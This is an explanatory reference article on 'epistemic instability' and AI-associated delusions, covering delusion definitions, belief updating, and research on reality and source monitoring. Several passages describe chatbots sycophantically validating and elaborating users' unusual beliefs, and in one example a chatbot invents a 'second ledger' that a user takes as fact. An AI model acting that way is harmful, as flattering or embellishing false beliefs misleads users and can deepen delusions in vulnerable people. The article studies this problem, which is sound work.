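# Epistemic instability: how beliefs lose touch with reality, self-control and counterevidence

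## What does epistemic instability mean?

Epistemic instability is a loosely defined term from recent psychiatry for a condition in which a person's way of forming and checking beliefs no longer reliably tracks reality. "Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge, and the problem is more in how the person forms and tests beliefs than in any single belief. Psychiatrists have mostly used the term in writing about people who developed delusions during long conversations with AI chatbots. Readers have to infer its meaning from a handful of papers.

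### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase entered the debate about chatbots in July 2025, when the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and colleagues posted a preprint, *Delusions by design*. In the abstract they report a growing concern that chatbots may "reinforce epistemic instability, blur reality boundaries and disrupt self-regulation". They don't define these three harms there or explain whether the first causes the other two, includes them or just tends to occur with them.

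The wording changed in March 2026, when the same twelve authors published a successor in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*. According to a commenter who quoted its abstract under Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*, the concern is now that chatbots "could reinforce epistemic instability and blur reality boundaries". Self-regulation is missing from this wording and from a short abstract of July 2026, in which Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) went back to the old title. Neither wording comes with a definition.

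The cut is weak evidence of a change of view, because Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues still included a loss of self-regulation in their account of the problem. In August 2026, *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) described night-time chatbot use and lost sleep alongside rising conviction, and mentioned cases in which compulsive use did more damage than the resulting belief.

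The preprint calls for safeguards that "support epistemic security in vulnerable users", so epistemic instability is presumably the lack of that security, or being unsure what to trust. *We Build Around It*, valethrum's commentary on the *Lancet Psychiatry* article, quotes the article's description of a person becoming "increasingly unmoored from consensus reality". Like an unmoored boat, a person's beliefs may drift steadily in one direction, which matters below.

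The term "epistemic instability" appeared a few months before Morrin and colleagues' preprint, in a context unrelated to AI. *Conceptualising Lived Experience in Mental Health Research* (2025) used it to describe how people in mental distress may no longer be able to depend on their knowledge of the world and themselves as their perceptions change. They can feel this loss, and the feeling of not knowing is part of their distress, whereas a person with a firm delusion may feel no such uncertainty. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) uses a similar term, "epistemic destabilisation", for a state separated by only a porous boundary from the experience of users, perhaps thousands of them, who explore consciousness and spiritual awakening with chatbots in online communities and treat the replies as revelation.

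### The ideas it rests on

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the conversation so far. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a narrative review, argues that in delusional talk, replies that fit the user's unusual premises become more probable as those premises fill the conversation. The review overstates this by saying that the probabilities derive entirely from the user's recent input. They also depend on training, and a company can train a model to push back.

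Training can also do the opposite by making a chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with and validate the user regardless of accuracy. Sycophancy arises at least partly because companies tune models on human ratings, and raters often reward an agreeable answer over a correct one. *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review by Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, points out that writers on delusions apply the term broadly, to validating a belief, elaborating on it, gushing, and mirroring the user's emotions. These behaviors could have quite different effects. For example, a chatbot that elaborates on a conspiracy theory gives the user new details to believe, which flattery alone does not.

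Psychiatric manuals define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not yield to conflicting evidence, though philosophers and psychiatrists still argue over that definition. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations (perceiving things that are not there) and disorganised thinking. The press took up the term "AI psychosis" in 2025, but it fits the reported cases badly. Most involve delusions, while hallucinations and disorganised thinking have been uncommon in the case series that Morrin and colleagues describe. They prefer "AI-associated delusions", which Morrin called "perhaps a more agnostic term" because it leaves open whether the chatbot caused the delusions. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* uses the popular label only as a descriptive shorthand and expressly does not propose a new syndrome.

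The concern is older than the terms now used for it. In August 2023 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* suggesting that chatbots might bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis*, summarises his reasoning. Talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine creates a "cognitive dissonance" that might trigger delusions in predisposed people, especially if the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. Østergaard had no verified cases, so he gave hypothetical examples. In one, a user thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. In another, a user thinks he has devised a planet-saving climate plan with its help. In a later editorial, *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard conceded that the concern had at that time been "merely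 based on speculation".

By the time Østergaard returned to the subject in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), users, relatives and journalists had been writing to him about episodes much like the ones he had made up. His emphasis had also shifted from the strangeness of talking to a machine to sycophancy. On this account, a user offers a slightly odd thought, the chatbot confirms it, the user returns with a bolder one, and both move further from reality with each round. The letters can't establish whether chatbots cause this, because the people who write to Østergaard already suspect that they do. He called for case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he says he is personally "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his opinion is "quite uninteresting"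 until someone tests the hypothesis.

### A working definition

Epistemic instability is not a diagnosis, and no published scale appears to measure it. The closest is a questionnaire on epistemic trust, mistrust and credulity, which measures a person's stance towards what other people tell them. *Replicability or revision* examines its German version. *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy* uses "epistemic disruption" to cover both rejecting nearly everything others communicate and accepting it with too little discrimination. A credulous person might well be easily misled by an agreeable chatbot. But a questionnaire about trust in other people would not identify someone who mistakes their own imaginings for something they were told.

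Since the literature supplies no definition to borrow, the following one is this reference's own. Epistemic instability is a condition in which a person's forming and checking of beliefs no longer tracks reality reliably. It has three parts:

1. The person misjudges where ideas came from, for example by taking something they imagined, or something a chatbot made up, for something they saw or read in a document.
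2. The person's confidence moves by more, or by less, than the strength of the evidence warrants.
3. The person's checks on their own thinking weaken. They stop pausing over a thought, sleeping on it or trying it out on somebody else.

The second part treats belief as a matter of degree. A person does not simply believe or disbelieve that it will rain; they hold it with some confidence, say 20%, and evidence should raise or lower that figure. Probability theory gives the size of the step. Write the confidence as odds, then multiply by how much likelier the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false:

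odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability of the evidence if false)

Being 20% confident in a belief means giving it odds of 1 to 4. Evidence that is four times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false brings the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. Someone who jumps to 95% on that evidence has reacted as if it were 76 times as likely, and someone who stays at 20% has treated it as worthless. People don't do this arithmetic in daily life, and it is used here only to judge whether a reaction was too big or too small. Morrin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. They treat a chatbot's statements as testimony and argue that a warm tone or a long memory can make that testimony seem more reliable than it is, so that each statement moves the user further than it should.

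This definition includes blurred reality boundaries in epistemic instability, a choice that Morrin and colleagues, who listed the two side by side, might not make. It therefore no longer makes sense to say that epistemic instability *causes* someone to confuse imagination with memory, because that confusion is now part of what the term means. But leaving out source-tracking, the weighing of evidence and self-checking would be worse, because it is hard to say what the term would then mean.

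Only some failures of self-regulation count as epistemic instability. Self-regulation covers sleep, mood and behaviour as well as thought, and it can fail while a person's judgement of evidence stays more or less intact. Morrin and colleagues know of people who, in a state resembling mania, neglected food, sleep and company for a grand project with a chatbot, but had no clearly delusional ideas. Østergaard suspects that chatbots contribute to mania chiefly through elated mood, racing thoughts and lost sleep, and only secondarily through false beliefs. Such people may be in serious trouble, but they have epistemic instability only if it affects how they form and check beliefs.

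The definition doesn't say how much unreliability counts as epistemic instability, and any threshold would be invented because there is no scale for measuring it. Everyone sometimes misremembers a source or gets carried away by a good argument, but the word "condition" implies something that persists and keeps producing errors of the same kind.

### Two senses of "unstable"

Instability can mean that a belief changes too easily or that a way of forming beliefs is unreliable. People confuse the two because the word suggests wavering, but an unreliable way of forming beliefs may produce a belief that never changes.

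Suppose a bookkeeper named Ruth notices some odd invoice numbers and begins discussing them with a chatbot in the evenings. On Monday she thinks her employer is hiding money. On Tuesday a colleague makes a cheerful remark about the firm and she drops the idea. On Wednesday, after one long reply from the chatbot, she again thinks her employer is hiding money, and also that the bank is helping him. She has seen no new documents. Her belief is unstable in the first sense, because it changes sharply in response to evidence that should barely have moved it.

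Two months later, Ruth has been certain for weeks. When an outside auditor finds nothing wrong with the accounts, she concludes that her employer bribed the auditor. She remembers reading about a "second ledger" in the files, although the expression came from the chatbot. She has stopped showing her reasoning to anyone. Her belief is now about as stable as a belief can be, but the process behind it is worse than it was in the first week, because it would have made her just as certain whether or not her employer was stealing. The working definition adopts this second sense of instability.

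Only the second sense fits the people whom Morrin and colleagues are worried about. Delusions are fixed by definition, so if epistemic instability meant nothing more than wavering, a person would be cured of it at the moment the delusion set. Wavering still counts when it comes from the same fault, as it did in Ruth's first week. By itself it is weak evidence of anything clinical. The participants in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* considered sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save others, and some gave incompatible verdicts on the same case within days, without new information or any reason to change. That is a problem for moral philosophers who treat such verdicts as data, and hardly a sign of illness. (Researchers also describe AI systems' own answers as unstable when they shift with the preceding conversation, a matter that *“AI Psychosis” in Context* takes up,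 but that is not the sense here.)

The two senses can also be stages of one process, as they are for Ruth. Morrin and colleagues place AI-associated delusions at the far end of a spectrum, where conviction is highly crystallised. The spectrum begins with "epistemic drift", their term for gradual, cumulative shifts in what feels true or plausible. Most users who drift presumably never reach the far end, but no population studies have shown this.

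An observer would need different tests to detect Ruth's instability in the first week and in the second month. In the first week, it would be enough to ask her the same question on several days and note how far her answer moved and how little had happened in between. By the second month, she would give the same answer every time, so the observer would have to show her the auditor's report and see whether her confidence dropped, ask what could persuade her that she was wrong, and ask where she first came across the second ledger. Morrin and colleagues expect psychiatry to need more assessments like these, which test a person's flexibility, because clinicians have long judged strange beliefs partly by whether the person's community shares them. That comparison gets harder to make when each user has a private conversation partner who agrees.

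## How does it differ from accurate belief and from an ordinary mistake?

A belief is accurate if the world is the way the believer takes it to be. Epistemic instability concerns how the person arrived at the belief and how they would respond to evidence against it. People who weigh evidence badly usually end up with more false beliefs, so inaccuracy and instability often occur together, but each can occur without the other.

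Suppose four people each believe that their partner is having an affair. Anna found the messages and her husband admitted it, so her belief is true and she has good grounds for it. Ben heard from a friend that his wife had been at dinner with a man who had his arm round her, but the man was her brother. Ben made an ordinary mistake. He had a decent reason to suspect something, and he dropped the suspicion when he learned who the man was.

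Carl is certain that his wife is unfaithful, but she isn't. Nothing she does with an evening could count in her favour, because he thinks a detailed account is rehearsed and takes any gap as a confession.

David is as certain as Carl and reasons in much the same way. He "saw it" in how his wife had folded the towels. She has been seeing a colleague since the spring, but David knows nothing about the affair. The German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers discussed a husband like this in his *General Psychopathology*, and held that a delusion of jealousy is still a delusion even if the wife is unfaithful. David is right by luck, since he would have read the towels the same way if she had been faithful. His way of forming beliefs is unreliable even though this belief is accurate, which makes him different from Ben, who was mistaken but had nothing much wrong with him.

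Many ordinary mistakes are less excusable than Ben's. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four two-sided cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule of the form "if a, then b". More than 90% choose wrongly, according to the philosopher Ema Sullivan-Bissett in *Irrationality* (2025), but when one experiment based the puzzle on the legal drinking age, 75% of the students got it right. Since nearly everyone makes this error and a change of wording largely removes it, it is poor evidence of a lasting condition.

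Self-deception is closer to Carl's case. Sullivan-Bissett's example is Katie, who believes that her wife is faithful despite the late nights, the new perfume and the whispered calls on a second phone. Katie's wishes influence how she interprets the evidence, but only while it leaves some room for interpretation. If she walked in on the affair and still believed her wife was faithful, philosophers would no longer call it self-deception. Psychiatrists use the term "reverse Othello syndrome" for a belief in a partner's fidelity that persists despite overwhelming evidence against it, and the philosopher Carolina Flores lists it among the delusions in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (2021).

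### Why falsity dropped out of the definition

David would not have had a delusion under the glossary of DSM-IV, the fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The glossary defined a delusion as a "false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality" that the person holds firmly despite what almost everyone else believes and despite "incontrovertible and obvious proof or evidence to the contrary". It excluded beliefs that the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accepts. The chapter on psychotic disorders in DSM-5, published in 2013, has a shorter definition that doesn't require the belief to be false, only fixed and "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence".

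The Imperfect Cognitions blog post *Delusions in DSM 5* (2013) sets these two wordings side by side, which makes the change look more complete than it was. DSM-5's glossary still contains the old definition, including the requirement that the belief be false, as Sullivan-Bissett's encyclopedia entry *Delusion* (2024) shows. David therefore has a delusion according to one part of the manual but not another.

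*Structure of the Psychotic Disorders Classification in DSM-5* (2013), written by the psychiatrists who revised the chapter, gives as their reason that it is "often difficult, if not impossible" to establish that a belief is false. A clinician can't follow David's wife around to check his belief, for example. Philosophers have a different reason, which Sullivan-Bissett also reports: a belief formed and maintained in exactly the way delusions are would arguably still be a delusion if it happened to be true.

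These reasons have different implications. If the only problem were that David's belief is hard to check, a private detective's report could settle whether he had been deluded all along. On the philosophers' argument, the report would be irrelevant, and that is the better view if the aim is to find out what has gone wrong with David. Jaspers listed certainty, resistance to correction, and false or impossible content as three rough marks of delusion, but he thought it "superficial and wrong" to treat delusions simply as false beliefs that nobody can correct.

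Some clinicians still include falsity in the definition of a delusion. The clinical guide *Delusions*, by Chen-MacLean and Ruble, defines a delusion as fixed, false and idiosyncratic. This is understandable, because a definition that mentions only fixity and conflicting evidence also covers many stubborn opinions about politics and football. According to DSM-5, a delusion can be hard to tell from a strongly held idea, and the difference depends partly on how firmly the person holds the belief despite clear evidence against it.

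The old wording required "incontrovertible" proof against a belief, but nobody can produce such proof against the existence of a secret agency that leaves no traces, so some delusions are untestable in practice. Other critics deny that delusions are beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence and guide action, and some delusions do neither very well. On one such view, a delusion is something the person imagines and mistakes for a belief.

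The same dispute arises over chatbot safeguards. *Delusion Is Not a Bug*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, objects to safeguards that treat the task as detecting delusions, arguing that clinicians understand a delusion as "a structure of conviction" and not simply as a false belief. A filter that looked only for false statements would miss David and might well flag Ben.

### When it is reasonable to stand firm

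If a belief doesn't have to be false to meet the definition, the definition depends heavily on how fixed the belief is, but people ought to hold some beliefs firmly. Suppose Mina and Tom are each 90% confident that the next train on their line will be on time. Mina, who is new to the line, has seen nine of ten trains run on time, while Tom has seen ninety of a hundred.

A Beta distribution can represent each person's belief as a curve showing how plausible they find each possible long-run rate of punctuality. Its two parameters here are the numbers of punctual and late trains, so Mina has Beta(9,1) and Tom has Beta(90,10). Confidence that the next train will be punctual is the first parameter divided by the sum of both, which is 90% for both people.

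Then five trains in a row are late. Each person adds five to the late count:

Mina: 9 ÷ (9 + 1 + 5) = 9 ÷ 15 = 60%

Tom: 90 ÷ (90 + 10 + 5) = 90 ÷ 105 ≈ 86%

Mina has lost 30 points of confidence and Tom about 4. Provided the line's underlying punctuality has not changed, both correctly applied the same rule to the same five trains. Tom would have to see fifty late trains before his confidence fell to 60%. An observer who knew only their confidence before and after might wrongly call Mina fickle or Tom stubborn.

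Philosophers describe what Tom has and Mina lacks in several ways. Brian Skyrms calls a probability resilient if it would stay close to its present value as relevant information came in, and he measures resilience by the largest shift that such information would cause. James Joyce, a philosopher at Michigan, distinguishes the balance of someone's evidence (how far it favours one side) from its weight (how much of it there is). Mina's and Tom's evidence has the same balance, but Tom has ten times as much of it. His curve is therefore narrower, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 9 for Mina's.

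Hannes Leitgeb uses stability to explain when a high probability amounts to plain belief. On his theory, rational belief starts from propositions that would stay more likely than not given any new information compatible with them. A person believes those propositions and whatever follows from them. In a fair lottery with a hundred tickets, "ticket 7 will lose" is 99% probable but not stable in this way, because its probability would fall to 50% if someone learned that the winner was either ticket 7 or ticket 12.

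Stability is not a virtue by itself. If Lena, like Mina, had seen ten trains, nine of them punctual, before the five late ones, but was still 86% confident afterwards, she would have Tom's confidence without his evidence. Carl might easily pass Leitgeb's test, because it concerns how a person's probabilities relate to one another, not where they came from. If he is certain of the affair, no evidence compatible with it will lower his confidence. To tell Tom from Lena, an observer has to know what each of them had seen, and clinicians seldom have evidence as clear as a count of trains.

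### Overvalued ideas, conspiracy beliefs and religious faith

Psychiatrists use the term "overvalued idea" for a conviction that takes over someone's life but makes sense given their character and history. A typical case is a man who loses a boundary dispute with a neighbour and spends twenty years and all his savings on appeals. Psychiatrists disagree about what separates this from a delusion. In the American diagnostic manual's usage, the man has an overvalued idea if he can still admit that he might be mistaken. In an older European tradition, the test is whether an outsider can understand how he came to the conviction, even if he has no doubts about it. A litigant who suffered a real injustice and can no longer imagine being wrong has a delusion by the American test and an overvalued idea by the European one. Under either test, he may have epistemic instability if each ruling against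 him only persuades him that another judge is corrupt.

Conspiracy beliefs can be just as resistant. Flores's example is the story that prominent Democrats ran a paedophile ring. It seems as detached from shared reality as many clinical delusions, but psychiatrists do not regard its believers as deluded. People mostly pick up conspiracy theories from other people, whereas someone with a delusion of persecution has often worked it out alone. Conspiracy theories are also about what is being done to everybody, while the person with the delusion usually believes the plot is against them personally.

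Sullivan-Bissett describes a dispute over whether that difference makes conspiracy beliefs reasonable. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that nearly everyone, including scientists, gets most of their beliefs by deferring to others, and that conspiracy theorists do the same but have the bad luck to be surrounded by unreliable people. Daniel Williams replies that a reason to trust outsiders somewhat less could hardly justify dismissing the overwhelming majority of scientists. He thinks such beliefs are irrational as beliefs but socially useful, because they raise the believer's standing in the group and do the believer little harm when they are wrong.

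Williams's account seems to fit the more extreme theories better, and it suggests a further contrast with delusions. If someone holds a belief for the company it brings, the belief should weaken when the company changes. Carl is losing his marriage and perhaps his friends over his belief, but he keeps it. The same person can have both a conspiracy theory and a delusion, however. A letter about vaccine refusal, *Conflating Capacity and Compliance* (2022), describes the two as "neither synonymous nor mutually exclusive". Someone might start with a theory that thousands share and conclude that the plotters have rewired his flat.

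The DSM glossary explicitly exempts shared religious beliefs from counting as delusions. Sullivan-Bissett reports critics' objections that no theory explains why sharing a belief should stop it from being a delusion, and that the exemption rules out group delusions by definition. The exemption makes more sense as a rough guide to how a person formed the belief. A child who accepts what her parents and teachers tell her about God is trusting them just as she did when she learned that the earth goes round the sun, so her faith is no sign of a fault in how she forms beliefs. But the guide can mislead. The founder of a small sect may have a delusion that the followers accept out of ordinary trust, in which case only the founder need be deluded, even though they all share the belief.

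### Can a deluded person respond to evidence?

Flores argues that people with delusions keep the capacity to respond rationally to evidence about the delusion, whereas the short DSM-5 formula suggests that evidence can't move them. In her view, obstacles she calls "masks" prevent them from using this capacity. She names three main kinds: strange experiences that keep recurring, motives for holding on to the belief, and biases in reasoning. A person can have a capacity without using it successfully most of the time. For example, someone who can run ten kilometres in under forty minutes may fail to do so when tired, injured or bored.

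Much of Flores's case rests on how patients respond to counterevidence. A woman known as J.K., who believed that she was dead, agreed that she could feel her heart beat. She also agreed that her interviewers would not feel theirs if they were dead, and concluded that her own death was an exception. The inference is bad, but she saw that the evidence counted against her belief and tried to reconcile the two, much as someone certain of having seen a miracle makes an exception to the laws of nature. The writer Esmé Weijun Wang, who also believed for a time that she was dead, recalled avoiding evidence that she was alive. Flores points out that someone whom evidence could not affect would have no reason to avoid it.

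Another patient, LU, changed her mind. When she was asked how she had known that her grandmother was dead, she said her grandmother had not moved and her eyes had been closed. LU acknowledged that she herself was moving and talking, and began to have doubts. Within a week the delusion appeared to have gone. This is only one patient, and something other than the conversation may have helped her recover.

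The most serious worry about this argument is that it proves too little. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels argue in *Delusions and Madmen* that the claim that believers must meet a minimal standard of rationality "risks collapsing into vacuity" unless the standard has definite content. The same problem applies to Flores. Her favourable conditions exclude exhaustion, strong motives and cognitive biases, and almost anybody would reason well if nothing were making them reason badly. A bias that never lifts is also hard to distinguish from a missing capacity. Some psychologists think that brain damage can impair the mechanism by which people evaluate beliefs, in which case there may be no intact capacity being masked.

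Flores can answer that the masks are sometimes removed. Conviction can vary within a single day, some patients argue themselves out of their delusions, and therapy that examines the evidence helps some others. This is a good answer for people who improve, but for patients whose conviction never shifts, she has to generalise from those whose conviction has, and she admits that this argument is inductive.

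Even so, her argument shows that it is ambiguous to ask how someone "would respond" to evidence. Carl might respond quite differently at three in the morning after a row than he would after a week of good sleep, talking to a sister he trusts. The working definition of epistemic instability concerns how he forms and checks beliefs in his actual life, so he can have the condition and still be worth reasoning with.

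### Could a delusion do someone's thinking any good?

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argues that some delusions help people to go on gaining knowledge, and she calls these delusions "epistemically innocent". *Depressive delusions* (Antrobus and Bortolotti, 2016) defines a belief or other mental state as epistemically innocent if it damages a person's grasp of reality but also brings it significant benefits that the person could not easily get from something less damaging. Being epistemically innocent doesn't make a belief justified, or good for the person overall.

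In *Delusions revisited*, on The Brains Blog, Bortolotti suggests that a delusion may be an emergency response. When someone's experience suddenly changes, so that she feels nothing, not even a breeze on her cheek, uncertainty about what is happening may paralyse her. An explanation, even a wild one, could end the paralysis and let her deal with the world again.

Antrobus and Bortolotti propose a more detailed mechanism for severe depression. In their example, Leslie has come to think of herself as inept and unlovable. Praise conflicts with this self-image, which makes her anxious. A healthier person would revise the self-image, but Leslie has largely lost the ability to do so and instead distorts the praise to fit it. A delusion that others mean her harm, or that she is guilty of something, then confirms what she already believed about herself. This reduces the conflict and preserves a coherent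 story about who she is.

But feeling less anxious does not mean that Leslie knows more, and she gains coherence by falsifying the evidence. She also comes to see her family and colleagues as more hostile than they are, which will distort much of what she might learn from them later. Bortolotti herself calls delusion "by far the hardest case to make" for epistemic innocence.

The requirement that nothing less damaging would do is even harder to meet. People with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, lack the usual emotional response to a familiar face. Smithies and colleagues cite patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain who also respond less to familiar faces but don't develop the delusion, and who evidently cope without it. Their experience may be less disturbing than it is in Capgras delusion, so the comparison doesn't refute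 Bortolotti. But to support her claim, she would need evidence of people who had equally disturbing experiences and coped worse because they had no delusion.

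## How do people tell what is real from what is imagined, and how does this fail?

The phrase "reality boundaries" covers at least three separate judgements. A woman may wonder whether she heard her phone buzz or imagined it, whether she locked the front door or only thought about locking it, and whether a friend who texts that he is moving to Mars means it. She could be bad at any one of these judgements and good at the other two.

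Psychologists have studied for decades how people judge whether they are perceiving or imagining something, and whether a memory comes from perception or imagination, but they disagree about what to call these judgements. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* calls the first "reality testing" and the second "reality monitoring". Clinicians also use "reality testing" for checking a belief against the world, so it is clearer to call both judgements "reality monitoring".

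Deciding whether something is meant literally or as fiction is a different kind of problem. Someone who takes a claim in a spy novel for fact may remember exactly where she read it but not realize that the author made it up. Or she may know this when she reads it, then months later remember the claim but not the novel. The later mistake is a failure of memory, and research on memory applies to it. Experiments with faint patterns and lists of words reveal little about the immediate mistake, which is the one a user would make by taking a chatbot's role play for a sincere report.

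### Memories carry no label

The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye developed the main account of how people judge where a memory came from. *Monitoring what is real* describes its later and broader form, the source monitoring framework. Memories aren't labeled with their origin, so people infer it from what the memories are like. If someone remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, she will probably conclude that she heard it on the radio. Other clues include the time and place, the emotions involved, and any trace of the mental work of thinking something up. On average, memories of real events contain more sensory detail and context, and fewer traces of that mental work, than memories of imagined events.

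These are only averages, so people make mistakes. Someone may have imagined an argument with her boss in great detail and barely noticed the real meeting that followed. Vivid memories are more likely to seem like memories of real events, according to *Investigating the roles of medial prefrontal and superior temporal cortex*. People can correct for this by considering whether the event is plausible. A woman with a vivid memory of flying over her school knows she must have dreamt it, but plausibility won't help her if she dreamt about an ordinary quarrel. *Research Review*, a survey of the literature on childhood maltreatment, describes how people without any psychiatric illness can mistake thoughts or dreams for real events. They can also mistake what someone else told them for their own memory, especially after leading or repeated questions.

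*Understanding source monitoring subtypes and their relation to psychosis* (Damiani, Donadeo and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes reality monitoring from telling two outside sources apart, such as something a person heard and something she read. Ruth, the bookkeeper who came to suspect her employer, confused two outside sources when she "remembered" reading in the files about a second ledger that a chatbot had made up. She had not confused imagination with reality in the strict sense, because both the files and the chatbot were outside her mind.

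### Seeing and imagining add up

*Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) explains why people can confuse seeing with imagining. Both seem to use the same system in the brain, so activity in that system could come from the eyes or from the imagination. Someone who imagines turning a couch to see whether it will go through a doorway has to use what she has learned from seeing and moving real objects. A separate system for imagining would prevent any confusion, but it would have to duplicate all of that learning. Brain recordings also suggest that people use one system for both.

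In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto it. All the participants believed they were only imagining the objects. One explanation is that people discount whatever matches what they are trying to imagine. If so, imagining something should make it harder to notice the real thing.

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested this against the opposite idea, that imagined and real images add together. Participants looked at flickering visual noise and imagined a grating (a patch of stripes) tilted to the left or right. They did this ten times, rating the vividness of their imagery from 1 to 5 each time. On the tenth attempt, without warning, a faint real grating gradually appeared in the noise, tilted the way they were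 imagining for some people and the opposite way for others. They then had to say whether a real grating had been on the screen. Each person could be tested with a real grating only once, because anyone who knows that one may appear will start looking for it.

In the model that the researchers favour, a person adds the strength of the imagined grating to that of the real one and judges it real if the total exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at 2.5. Suppose that Priya's imagined grating has a strength of 1.8 and the real one a strength of 1.0 (the full model also adds random noise):

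Same tilt: 1.8 + 1.0 = 2.8, which is above 2.5, so she judges the grating real.

Opposite tilts: 1.8 for one and 1.0 for the other, both below 2.5, so she thinks she imagined it.

If Priya discounted what she was imagining, she would subtract 1.8 instead of adding it, and she would be less likely to notice the grating when the tilts matched. The model also allows two ways for her to see something that isn't there. Her imagery could be so strong, say 2.7, that it crosses the threshold without any signal from the screen. Or her threshold could be so low, say 1.5, that even her usual imagery, at 1.8, seems real.

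The results fit addition. Among the 272 people in the analysis, 41% of those shown a grating that matched what they were imagining judged it real, compared with 25% of those shown one that did not match. In the matching group, people who judged the grating real also rated their imagery as more vivid on average (3.1) than those who thought they had imagined it (2.2). They might have been rating the real grating by mistake, so Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment with no grating. They kept recruiting until 40 usable participants had reported seeing the grating they were imagining, which took 461 people, 339 of whom remained after exclusions. Those who reported a grating again rated their imagery as more vivid than those who did not.

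In the first experiment, however, Dijkstra and Fleming left out 36 people who reported a grating with the wrong tilt. When the imagined tilt differed from the one shown, the wrong tilt was the imagined one, so the analysis may have dropped some of the clearest cases of confusion. The 25% therefore doesn't include everyone in that group who thought they had seen something real.

Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that Perky may have got the opposite result because her sample was small, or because people's thresholds depend on what they expect. Expectations could matter here because hardly anyone in 1910 would have suspected a hidden projector.

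In a 2025 brain-imaging study in *Neuron*, described in Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, Dijkstra and colleagues asked participants to look for a faint tilted pattern while imagining either the same pattern or its opposite. The pattern was present half the time. Participants again reported more patterns when they were imagining the one they were looking for, even when the screen showed only noise. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region behind the temples, was higher when people reported a pattern, whether or not there was one. The researchers think that this activity reflects the combined strength of seeing and imagining, and that another region, the anterior insula, compares it with the threshold. But the scans show only that the activity and the judgement occur together. To test whether the activity causes the judgement, Dijkstra hopes to stimulate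 the fusiform gyrus and see whether things seem more real.

The strength of an experience can't be the only thing that people use to judge whether it is real. According to *Imagery*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that people take vivid appearances for real and faint ones for imaginary. But people can vividly imagine impossible things, and they can often move an imagined object at will, which they can't do with a real one. Dijkstra gives the example of a pink elephant, which people will probably not take for real however vividly they imagine it. Her group has begun to test how much background knowledge, such as knowing that elephants aren't pink, matters.

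People also get little warning when they mistake imagination for reality. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) asked 102 people in one experiment and 111 in another to look for gratings in noise over many trials and report their confidence each time. Imagining the grating made people readier to report one. If they had noticed this effect as it happened, they should have been less confident when they said yes, but their confidence shifted along with their answers. When asked afterwards, participants showed some awareness that imagining had affected them. This awareness was unrelated to how well their confidence had allowed for the effect on individual trials, so people can know they are prone to this mistake and still feel sure when they make it.

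### Hallucinations, delusions and source errors

People with psychosis do worse on these tests, as we would expect if failures of reality monitoring contribute to psychosis. Damiani and colleagues combined 44 studies covering 1,566 patients and 1,175 healthy people. In a typical task, a participant hears some words, imagines hearing others, and later has to remember which were which. On average, patients scored 0.46 standard deviations lower than healthy people. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, about a third of patients do better than the average healthy person. The gap was widest for things participants had imagined.

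Patients mistook their own thoughts for something from outside more often than healthy people did, by 0.41 standard deviations. They also made more of the opposite error, by 0.37. A poor memory for sources in general would produce both. *The noise in our brain* (Damiani, Cavicchioli and colleagues, 2023) looked at seven studies that separate the ability to tell sources apart from a tendency to favour one answer. Patients were clearly worse at telling sources apart, by 0.65 standard deviations. The difference in tendency was almost as large (0.59) but not statistically significant, and seven studies are too few to rule out a real one.

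The earlier meta-analysis compared 234 patients who had hallucinations with 217 who did not, because comparing patients with healthy people doesn't show which symptoms the errors go with. The only clear difference in errors was that patients with hallucinations mistook something internal for something external more often, by 0.41 standard deviations. This makes sense if hearing a voice partly involves mistaking one's own inner speech for someone else's.

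The evidence about delusions is thinner. Only 19 of the 44 studies examined whether source monitoring was related to the severity of symptoms, and seven of those found a relationship for at least one kind of symptom. *The Reality Monitoring Deficit as a Common Neuropsychological Correlate* lists symptoms that researchers have linked to these errors, including hallucinations, disorganisation and "alien control", the delusion that someone else is directing one's thoughts or movements. A person with that delusion has, in effect, attributed her own actions to somebody else. But the content of many delusions involves no such mistake. Carl, who is certain that his wife is unfaithful, need not have misheard anything or forgotten who said what.

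Even the link with hallucinations is less certain outside the clinic. Moseley, Aleman and colleagues (2021), in *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population*, tested 1,394 people at eleven sites and online. Those who reported more hallucinatory experiences were no more likely to remember an imagined word as one they had heard, but they were more likely to report hearing speech in a burst of noise that contained none. The link therefore depended on whether the task tested what people were hearing or what they remembered hearing.

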